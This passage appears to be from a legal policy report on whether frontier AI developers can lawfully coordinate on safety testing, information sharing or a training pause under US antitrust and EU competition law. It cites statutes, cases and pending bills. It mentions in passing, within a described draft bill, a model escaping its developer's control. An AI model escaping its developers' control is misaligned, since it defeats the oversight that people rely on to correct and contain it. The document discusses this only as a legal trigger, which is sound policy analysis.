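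The intermediary must also keep what it learns confidential. The oil companies in *Todd* had an outside consultant process their salary data, but this did not protect them from the lawsuit, because the data still reached competitors in a usable form. The contract should forbid the intermediary's staff from advising any developer on its products and limit how long they may keep the records.

Developers can also limit the data that the intermediary sees. A developer could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's training log and hand over only the fingerprint. If the developer later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The intermediary would ask for the log only after a credible complaint. This method cannot detect a training run that the developer never logged, so the intermediary would still need some way to check that the logs account for all of the developer's chips.

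### Aggregation and delay

The agencies generally accepted certain surveys of prices and wages among healthcare providers from 1996 until 2023, when they withdrew the policy. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. Justice Department officials later argued that modern data analysis can draw current conclusions even from old, pooled data.

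Four developers could not have met the requirement for five contributors. In a small group, combining figures may not hide them, because each developer can subtract its own share from the total. If two developers publish their combined compute, each can work out the other's exactly. With three, each learns only the total for the other two. If that total rises sharply during a pause, an honest developer knows that one or both of the others have broken the promise, but not which, and may resume training itself. Aggregation works much better for incident statistics, such as how often a kind of attack succeeds across the industry, because nobody needs to identify a culprit.

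Old information is also less useful for predicting a rival's next move. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to train its models only on private rental data at least 12 months old. A year-old AI training schedule is usually harmless to share, but it comes too late for checking a six-month pause. Even a three-month delay would let a developer that cheated from the first day train for half the pause before anyone found out. Developers should send urgent security warnings at once, but they can delay the fuller account of an incident until the affected model is on the market.

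### Separate teams and careful minutes

Companies planning a merger often give sensitive data to a "clean team", a small group that analyses it and passes on only approved conclusions. Developers could do the same with test results on unreleased models. Nobody on the team would work on prices, launches, training plans or sales, and members would wait perhaps six months before moving to that work. Chief executives should not see the raw results either, since they decide when to launch.

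A clean team is less suitable for sharing details of safeguards, because the engineers who learn how a rival blocks a dangerous request need to use that knowledge in their own model. The agreement should instead limit what developers share to methods that already work, and exclude plans for future products. Small developers may also have too few safety engineers to keep any of them away from product work, so they would depend more on the intermediary.

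The lawyers who approve the agendas and attend the meetings should also keep the minutes and log every file the parties exchange, with the reason for sending it. Having lawyers keep the records does not make the exchanged facts privileged, and plaintiffs can usually obtain them in a lawsuit, so the minutes should be accurate and plain. If an engineer mentions that his company's next model will be ready in June, counsel should object and record the objection in the minutes. Counsel for the other developers should record that their companies did not ask for the date, and should keep the date from anyone who plans their launches.

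## Use statutes, agency review and government involvement

Good drafting gives developers better arguments, but they can use those arguments only after someone has sued them. Some statutes and government procedures help earlier, either by settling how a court must treat an agreement or by letting developers learn whether an agency objects to it. Each covers only certain people and conduct, and most don't cover agreements to pause, for which developers need the most help.

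| Protection | Who has it | What it gives | Does it cover a timed pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research statute (NCRPA) | Parties to a joint research venture | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | No |
| Standards statute (2004) | The standards body, but not the companies that take part | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Parties to an agreement that the federal government starts, approves and supervises | A defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims | Possibly |
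| State action | Companies carrying out a state's policy under its supervision | Immunity from federal antitrust law | Possibly |
| Petitioning | Anyone who asks government to act | Immunity for asking | Only for requesting one |
| Agency letter or opinion | The companies that asked for it | A statement of one agency's view | Only as far as that agency is concerned |

### Joint research under the NCRPA

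Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984. Felstead recounts that its supporters argued the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. The Act covers any "joint venture", which includes a contract between two companies to run experiments, test prototypes or exchange research information, even if they do not set up a new company. Two developers that test each other's models would very probably qualify.

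Such a venture has automatic protection from per se condemnation under federal law and similar state law. A court must judge it by its reasonableness, "taking into account all relevant factors affecting competition".

The parties can also limit their damages by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing. The notice names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives, and the government publishes a summary. For conduct the notice covers, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, plus interest and costs. In the earlier example, three developers cause a loss of $200 million and two settle for $20 million each. With notice, the third would owe $160 million plus interest instead of $560 million.

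The Act does not cover most promises that would slow developers down. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict what a party produces outside the venture or how it markets and provides its products. It also excludes most limits on a party's other research, unless the parties need them to protect confidential information. A promise not to train a larger model therefore falls outside the Act. A promise to withhold a model that fails a safety test probably does too, because it restricts what a party may sell.

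Exclusion from the Act does not make a promise unlawful. A court judges an excluded promise as if the Act did not exist, and may well apply the rule of reason to a genuine safety standard. The notice should describe the testing separately from any promise about releases, so that the protected part is clear. But the two should not be split into unconnected contracts, because the parties may need to show that the promise serves the testing.

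### Standards bodies and the companies in them

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the NCRPA to standards bodies. To qualify, a body must be open to all interests, keep them in balance, follow due process, decide by consensus, and allow appeals. The Act protects a qualifying body when it writes or interprets a voluntary standard or checks products against one. A body accredited by the American National Standards Institute would probably qualify. The Frontier Model Forum would have difficulty qualifying because developers control it.

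The Act does not protect the companies that take part. Its definition of a standards development organisation excludes "the parties participating in" it, and a separate provision leaves the law on those parties unchanged. If a developer's engineers rig a test while serving on the committee, the developer can still owe treble damages, even if the organisation owes only single damages.

*Hydrolevel*, the boiler-code case, shows why Congress might draw the line there. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers gained nothing from the misleading letter but paid most of the damages. Under the 2004 Act, a body in its position would owe single damages if it had given notice, while the manufacturer behind the letter would have no protection. Because the Act reduces what an established body can lose, it should make it easier to persuade one to write an AI test.

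### Agreements for the national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the one federal statute here that could shelter a pause made by agreement. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government direct industry in emergencies. Under section 708, competitors can make a "voluntary agreement" in these steps:

1. The president, or a senior official acting for him, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.
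2. The official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, then develops the agreement with the companies in meetings that the government chairs and records.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement and actively supervises it. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

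Companies that follow the agreement have a defence to civil and criminal claims under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. They must prove that their conduct was within the agreement's terms. They lose the defence if the plaintiff shows that they acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic, holding an open meeting in May 2020 and publishing an agreement in August on making and distributing medical supplies. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, while a pause would keep models from customers, so a plaintiff could argue that Congress never intended section 708 to cover a pause. The developers could answer that the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which a model skilled at hacking might endanger. The text requires an agreement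 to "help provide for the national defense" but does not say it must increase production.

The larger obstacle is political, because companies cannot start the procedure themselves. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". If the administration changed its mind, it would gain influence over which developers had to stop, and smaller companies might fear that as much as a private cartel.

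### Supervision by a state

States can restrict competition in ways that private companies cannot. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the ordinary market to support prices. Growers would have broken the law by arranging this themselves, but the Court held that Congress had not intended the Sherman Act to restrain state action.

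Private companies can share this immunity if they pass the two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California had required wine producers to set resale prices and wholesalers to follow them, but no official reviewed the prices. The Court therefore denied immunity, describing the arrangement as essentially private price fixing under "a gauzy cloak of state involvement."

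In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. When beauticians and shopping-centre kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and others to stop. A state statute made the board an agency, but nobody independent had reviewed the letters. The Court held 6–3 that a board needs active supervision if active participants in the market hold a controlling number of its seats. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a competitor.

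If California created a board to decide when developers must pause, state officials would therefore have to review each decision, unless people outside the industry controlled the board. A state department with no experts on frontier models might approve whatever the developers proposed, which would not count as supervision. State-action immunity protects the developers only from antitrust law. Opponents could still object that one state may not govern an industry that sells everywhere, and Congress could override the state's law.

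### Petitions and binding laws

Developers who want everyone to slow down can jointly ask a legislature to require it. In the leading case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), eastern railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking, and helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint efforts to influence legislation, even if the companies hope to destroy their competitors. This protection does not cover shams, such as a series of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival.

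The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects developers from antitrust liability for jointly asking the government to act and for any harm that results if the government agrees. It does not protect a private agreement to pause development while Congress considers the request. The Washington trial lawyers' boycott was not protected, even though it led to a new law. A judge may also admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of another agreement, so developers should keep lobbying meetings separate from meetings about their own safety work.

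If a law requires a pause, complying with it raises no conspiracy problem because the companies have not agreed to anything. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords in Berkeley, California, argued that the city's rent control was price fixing. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had imposed the ceiling on its own authority, so landlords who all charged the maximum rent were obeying the same law rather than conspiring.

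The US government has already issued one such command, forcing Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. If the government had given every leading developer the same order, subscribers would have lost service from all of them and had no section 1 claim.

The protection extends only as far as the law does. If a statute requires a 60-day wait before release and developers agree to wait 90 days, the extra 30 days are their own agreement and are not protected. A state law that merely requires companies to settle the length of the wait among themselves resembles the wine scheme in *Midcal* and, like that scheme, needs state supervision to be protected.

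### Encouragement and the White House accord

Officials often encourage conduct they have no power to authorise. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to keep it from lowering prices. They told the court that federal officials had known of and approved the programme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the buying, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and "none other would suffice".

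The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 gives them no more protection than the oil companies had. A president cannot repeal the Sherman Act by signing a document, and the accord counts as a section 708 agreement only if the government followed that section's steps. The administration could decline to sue over conduct it had encouraged, but a state or a subscriber could still sue.

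The accord's contents need little protection from antitrust law because each signatory can set up the monitoring and auditing alone, and neither measure delays a product. The risk is that the signatories later meet to agree on how long an auditor's review should take, and release nothing in the meantime. A plaintiff would then treat the accord as the start of that arrangement. Their lawyers should not let them cite the president's approval as permission for anything beyond the accord's text.

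### Business review letters and advisory opinions

Developers can ask the Justice Department to review an agreement before they carry it out. The Department responds with a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge the agreement. Felstead calls this route "more onerous" than new guidance because each group of companies must make its own request.

The Department reviews only proposed conduct, so developers cannot use the procedure to clear talks they have already held. They must disclose everything relevant. For a safety agreement, the file should include:

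- the full draft, with its tests, thresholds and any side letters;
- the parties, their products and their shares of each market;
- the information they will exchange, and who will see it;
- the reason for each restriction, and the milder options they rejected.

The Department publishes the request with its answer, and later the supporting documents, though the parties can ask it to keep commercial secrets out of the public file. In the early 1990s, it committed to trying to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents it needs. Collecting those documents can take much longer. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the Department promised answers within seven days and gave several quickly. It could do the same after an AI emergency.

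The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites the Department's July 2020 letter to Avanci as a model. Avanci, which licenses patents on behalf of many owners, had proposed a single licence covering their 5G patents for cars. The Department found the plan "unlikely to harm competition", partly because carmakers could still negotiate with each owner separately. The equivalent in a safety agreement is each developer's freedom to decide when to release a model that has passed the test.

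A letter describes the Department's intentions on the day it is sent. The Department remains free to sue later, although its regulations state that it has never prosecuted anyone for conduct that the parties fully disclosed and a favourable letter covered. It can also revise its view without suing. In 2015, it raised no objection to new patent rules at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Five years later, under a different head of the Antitrust Division, it wrote again to say its earlier analysis had become outdated.

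The Federal Trade Commission's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The Commission may give one on a new and substantial question or on a matter of significant public interest, and an AI safety agreement would probably meet either condition. The Commission can withdraw its opinion, but it will not proceed against a company for having relied on it in good faith, if the company disclosed everything and stops promptly when told to. More often the staff give the opinion, and a staff opinion does not bind the commissioners. The Commission's rules set no deadline for either kind.

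Neither document binds private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the courts. *Buist* could have gone ahead even if the Department had approved everything the four companies did. A judge may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive, as Mondaq points out, particularly on whether an unfamiliar arrangement should be judged under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs could also quote a refusal, which would leave the developers worse off than if the agency had said nothing.

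On 17 September 2026, the Department's antitrust chief, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that nobody had asked for a meeting. Three weeks later, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Asking for an exemption differs from submitting a draft agreement for review. A request for a letter could also be pending without the public knowing, because the Department publishes requests only when it answers them.

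Developers would probably do best to limit their first request to joint testing and a common standard. They could expect a favourable answer and could cite it in later disputes. If they also included a timed pause, the Department might delay or refuse the whole request.

### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

For 24 years, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in 2000. The guidelines described how the agencies analysed joint work. They also set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge it, including one for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market.

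The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They said, among other reasons, that the guidelines did not account for two decades of court decisions or for technologies such as AI, and that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the Commission's chairman, dissented. According to aicentral, he has since called the withdrawal a decision "made entirely out of spite and resentment".

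In February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% zone for joint research and development. Under its proposal, a venture that outgrew its limit would keep the protection for two more years, so that success did not immediately expose it to a challenge. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, also supported the 20% limit in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance*. For research ventures, it preferred the old guidelines' test of whether at least three independent research efforts outside the venture could compete closely with it.

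These percentages would do little for the leading developers. If three of them held 35%, 25% and 15% of the market for advanced chatbots, their combined share would be 75%, three times ICLE's higher limit. ITIF's test is more promising for a joint project between two developers, because at least three capable rivals might remain outside. But a safety agreement usually works better with more members, and each developer that joins leaves one fewer rival outside. The zones in the old guidelines and ICLE's proposal would also exclude anything illegal per se, so neither would help with a naked pause.

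Two other proposals have no market-share limit. ICLE would presume that a data exchange is lawful if an independent third party runs it, the data is pooled or anonymous, it excludes current business plans, and any company in the market can join on equal terms. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the US Department*, proposed a safe harbour for AI standards with "objective technical and safety goals", including common testing methods and categories for incident reports. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Commission, would still exclude naked agreements on output. Of the submissions described here, his comes closest to what a developer needs to sign a testing agreement, but it would not help developers agree to a slowdown.

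Comments closed in May. In July, aicentral reported that the agencies had issued no replacement, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way. Woodward's remarks in September concerned a smaller step, updating the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity to cover new AI threats. Complete guidelines would explain how the agencies intended to use their discretion, but they could not create an exemption that Congress had not enacted.

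### The dispute over an exemption

The developers' requests have grown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as asking only for guidance on permissible safety coordination. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pacing "are legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote, which Holland & Knight quotes, mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". In October, Koenig reported an approach that went further, towards a broad exemption.

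"Waiver" is a misleading word for what Amodei wants, because the agencies can waive only their own right to sue. Subscribers and states could still sue unless Congress barred them.

The developers do have evidence that legal uncertainty affects harmless cooperation. ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum to counter "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies an advanced model by collecting its outputs. The companies were unsure how much the law let them share. This example is not purely about safety, since stopping copies also protects their sales. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety, which weakens the case for urgency.

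Officials of both parties have opposed an exemption, for different reasons:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, speaking for himself, objected to companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together. Regulations would keep challengers out, he said, and "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination.
- **Stanley Woodward** thought that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, but invited developers to bring him specific problems.
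- **Lina Khan**, who led the Commission under President Biden, said that current laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".
- **Jonathan Kanter**, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".
- **David Sacks**, the presidential adviser, saw the request as a pretext for a cartel.

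Woodward and Kanter are right about joint testing and warnings of attacks, but existing law may well condemn a pause, however genuine the danger. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That applies to a company that could be careful alone, but not to one that would lose its customers by doing so. Khan's answer has a similar gap, because product-safety law can punish a careless developer, but usually only after the harm, and it doesn't assure a careful developer that its rivals will be careful too.

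Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, spoke for companies outside the leading group when he objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Lawmakers have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Distrust of the developers' motives is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but it does not help a lawyer determine whether a particular pause is legal.

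Felstead has made the most detailed case for a narrow mechanism. He proposes that Congress amend the NCRPA to cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. Only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability, would trigger these restrictions, and the process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. He insists that developers should generally remain subject to antitrust scrutiny.

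His amendment would not be enough to protect a pause. Under the NCRPA, courts judge a venture by the rule of reason, considering factors "affecting competition". Since *Professional Engineers*, those factors have not included the safety of people outside the market. A pause could therefore escape the per se rule under the amended Act and still lose, because it plainly reduced output and the court could not count its main benefit. The parties would, however, face only single damages. To protect the pause, Congress would also have to tell courts to consider the danger it is meant to reduce, or let an official approve the agreement in advance.

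Congress has tried advance approval for drug makers. A 2006 law on pandemics and bioterrorism let the health secretary bring competing companies together to discuss vaccines and treatments, and let the Attorney General grant antitrust exemptions to agreements they submitted. A similar law for AI would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because an official would have to examine each agreement before it took effect, but it would not satisfy critics who distrust the officials as well as the companies.

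In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about an exemption for AI developers that coordinate on safety. The experts most commonly answered that developers need no exemption but that guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, and one stressed that replies should be prompt. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under current law. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear limits.

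The survey usefully records arguments, but it is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks, because the Chamber chose the panel and published neither names nor numbers. The guidance the experts prefer also would not prevent private lawsuits. Guidance may be enough for a testing agreement that a court would probably uphold anyway, but a company that joined a pause in reliance on an agency's opinion would still risk treble damages.

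### Bills in Congress

Some senators had quietly worked on an exemption before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. The Congressional Record shows an amendment by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, under the heading "Collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning the senators had filed it but the Senate had not yet voted on it.

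A House amendment by Republican Bob Latta limits its exemption in two ways. The text published by the House Rules Committee withholds immunity if the Attorney General or the Commission determines that the companies are not acting in good faith or are unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. It also preserves private suits over anything outside the exemption. The good-faith limit would discourage abuse but make the protection less certain, because a developer might cooperate under one administration and lose its immunity under the next.

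A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, with its antitrust protection, to 2035. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the bill would also ensure that the term "cyber threat indicator" covers AI-related threats. The bill would help developers exchange warnings, but it would not help them agree on the pace of development.

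Other bills would replace agreements between developers with legal duties. Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A developer that stopped under the judge's order would not need an antitrust exemption. But the draft would cover only extreme and imminent dangers, so it would not produce the gradual slowdown that Amodei advocates.

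Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan's revised outline, published on 19 November, would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

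Negotiators had not settled the defence bill by early December, so developers could not yet count on any exemption in it. Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that many voters cared about AI but that the party had not decided how to organise its work on it. Developers who sign an agreement before Congress acts could include a clause that suspends any promise needing an exemption until the exemption becomes law. With that clause, the joint testing could begin at once.

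## Check the agreement against European and British law

An exemption from Congress would not protect developers in Europe, where they sell the same models. EU competition law reaches any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU (Hua and Belfield, 2021). Their article, *AI & Antitrust*, in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, was the first detailed study of how that law applies to cooperation between AI companies. It examined 14 kinds of cooperation, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and concluded that they should raise no serious concerns if companies structure them carefully. That conclusion still looks right for joint testing and common standards. A pause is much harder to defend, and decisions since 2021 have changed the arguments available for it.

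### Article 101

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise not to train a larger model could count as a limit on production, technical development and investment.

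A restriction "by object" is so harmful by nature that a competition authority need not prove its effects. Hua and Belfield include limits on output and payments to a competitor for delaying a product in this category. For any other agreement, the authority must show a harmful effect on the market.

This division resembles the American one between the per se rule and the rule of reason, but a European defendant who loses the argument over classification has another chance. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

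1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In *Matra Hachette* (1994), the EU's lower court said that any anticompetitive practice can in principle qualify for exemption, but by-object restrictions rarely do.

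Article 101(3), which Hua and Belfield compare to the rule of reason, allocates the burden of proof differently. American plaintiffs must first prove harm to competition, and most fail. In Europe, once an authority has established a by-object restriction, the companies must prove all four conditions with "convincing arguments and evidence".

European law also defines an agreement broadly. The definition covers gentlemen's agreements and even partial or conditional understandings that companies reach while still negotiating. Developers who exchange conditional promises to slow down are therefore probably taking a greater risk under European law than under American law.

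The European Commission, which enforces Article 101 alongside national authorities, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can also sue, though under EU law they recover their actual loss, not triple damages. A prohibited agreement is automatically void, so the parties could not enforce a pause against a developer that broke it.

### The washing machines that CECED withdrew

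In the 1990s, European washing machines carried energy labels from A, the most efficient class, to G. Members of CECED, the appliance makers' trade association, agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient classes. The participating companies made more than 95% of European sales, and the machines they agreed to drop accounted for 10% to 11% of the market.

The European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because buyers lost some of the cheaper machines and makers could no longer compete by selling them, but it announced an exemption in February 2000. It calculated that buyers would recover the higher price of a more efficient machine through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they used it and what they paid for power. Public information campaigns and a target for average consumption would have been less effective. The makers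 also still competed on price, brand and performance.

The Commission also counted benefits to people who were not buying a washing machine. Machines that used less electricity meant less pollution from power stations, and the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that this would have given consumers a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers had gained nothing. An American court could not have reasoned that way under *Professional Engineers*.

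*CECED* is the best European precedent for a safety standard, because nearly a whole industry agreed to withdraw products and the Commission allowed it. It is a much weaker precedent for a pause, because the manufacturers withdrew their least efficient washing machines when better ones were already on sale, whereas developers who pause hold back their best models. The Commission could also measure the electricity saved, but nobody can yet measure how much a pause would reduce the chance of a disaster.

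### The carmakers' AdBlue tanks

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can use more of the solution before refilling. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean their exhaust beyond what the law required, although the technology allowed it.

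In the *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because this was its first cartel decision based solely on a limit on technical development.

The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation had raised no concern. They could standardise the filler neck for AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the liquid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. AI developers could similarly agree on a format for incident reports, set quality standards for test data or build testing software together.

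In a second car case, in April 2025, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles. Among other things, the companies had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. Developers who agreed not to advertise safeguards stricter than their common standard would repeat that mistake.

### A safety standard and a pause under the four conditions

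The two car cases involved limits on improvement, while the *CECED* washing-machine agreement set a minimum standard. A promise to withhold any model that fails a published test resembles *CECED* if developers remain free to exceed the standard. A pause limits technical development more directly than the AdBlue agreement did. Developers could reply that the carmakers suppressed a cleaner product, while a pause would delay a dangerous one. That argument is relevant to exemption, but the pause could still be treated as a restriction by object.

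| Condition for exemption | Common test before release | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement or progress | Likely, if the test finds faults that hurt users | Doubtful, unless the parties can name the safety work that needs the time |
| Fair share for consumers | Buyers get safer models | Buyers wait for better models in return for a reduction in risk that is hard to prove |
| Only indispensable restrictions | Met if a model can go on sale as soon as it passes | The parties must show why tests or staged release would not be enough |
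| Competition survives | Developers still compete on price, ability and extra safeguards | Existing models still compete, but competition to release the next ones stops |

A pause might be easier to justify if developers had just discovered a specific danger in their models and needed six weeks to write a test for it. They could then point to the work that required the delay and the date it would end.

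### The 2023 guidelines on standards

The European Commission replaced its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023. Under the chapter on standards, a standard normally falls outside Article 101(1) if anyone may help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with it, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement to withhold models that fail a test does not meet the third of these requirements, because the parties have promised to comply. It could still be lawful, but the parties would have to show that it did not restrict competition in practice or that it qualified for exemption.

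A new chapter on sustainability agreements is more generous. It contains what lawyers call a soft safe harbour, meaning that the Commission considers agreements within it unlikely to harm competition. A sustainability standard qualifies if it meets six conditions:

- The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
- Companies that do not want to take part have no duty to comply.
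- The parties may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to go further.
- They exchange only the sensitive information that the standard really requires.
- Outsiders can adopt the standard later on equal terms.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the parties have no more than 20% of any affected market.

The third condition would help developers most because it allows a binding promise. The sixth might cause trouble because the leading developers together have far more than 20% of the market for advanced chatbots, so they would have to show that the standard did not significantly raise the price or lower the quality of models. They could probably meet that condition with a three-week test that most models pass, but not with a pause, since buyers would have to use older models.

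It is uncertain whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly, and their examples include human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as pollution. The list is open, so a test that keeps AI models from attacking power grids could arguably qualify as protecting infrastructure. But the Commission wrote the chapter mainly with environmental and social goals in mind. For that reason, Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, treats the safe harbour as unavailable to AI developers. Developers would still be wise to meet all six conditions, because doing so also helps under the ordinary rules.

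El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) cites Grant Murray, a British academic, who points out that competition lawyers have already had this debate about sustainability. In both fields, a careful company bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit. The article also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies sign impressive principles without showing that they meet them, as some did with distant climate targets. A standard with published results would be a reasonable defence against both problems.

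### Counting people who are not customers

The 2023 guidelines also cover "collective benefits", meaning benefits to the wider public. The Commission will count these only if the people who benefit include the product's buyers or overlap substantially with them, and it will count only the buyers' share. For instance, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air.

Suppose that a safety standard costs AI subscribers €100 million a year through delays and higher prices, and that subscribers are a tenth of the people it protects. If it prevents €2 billion of expected damage, spread evenly among those people, the subscribers' share is €200 million and the standard passes. If it prevents €500 million, their share is €50 million and the standard fails, although society gains five times what subscribers lose. Under the reasoning in *CECED*, the whole €500 million would have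 counted.

Even the narrower approach is better for developers than American law. A disaster that hit everyone would hit subscribers too, so the parties can at least raise catastrophic risk with a European authority. They would still need evidence for their figures, because the Commission expects parties to describe the benefits clearly and show that they are likely. A general fear of catastrophe would not meet either requirement.

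### Wouters, Meca-Medina and their limits

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has sometimes held that private rules fall outside Article 101(1) because they served the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden its members to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this limited competition but held that the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law, since a lawyer must keep secrets that an auditor may have to report. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspension for doping. The Court upheld the anti-doping rules on the same reasoning, because they protected fair sport and athletes' health and were not excessive.

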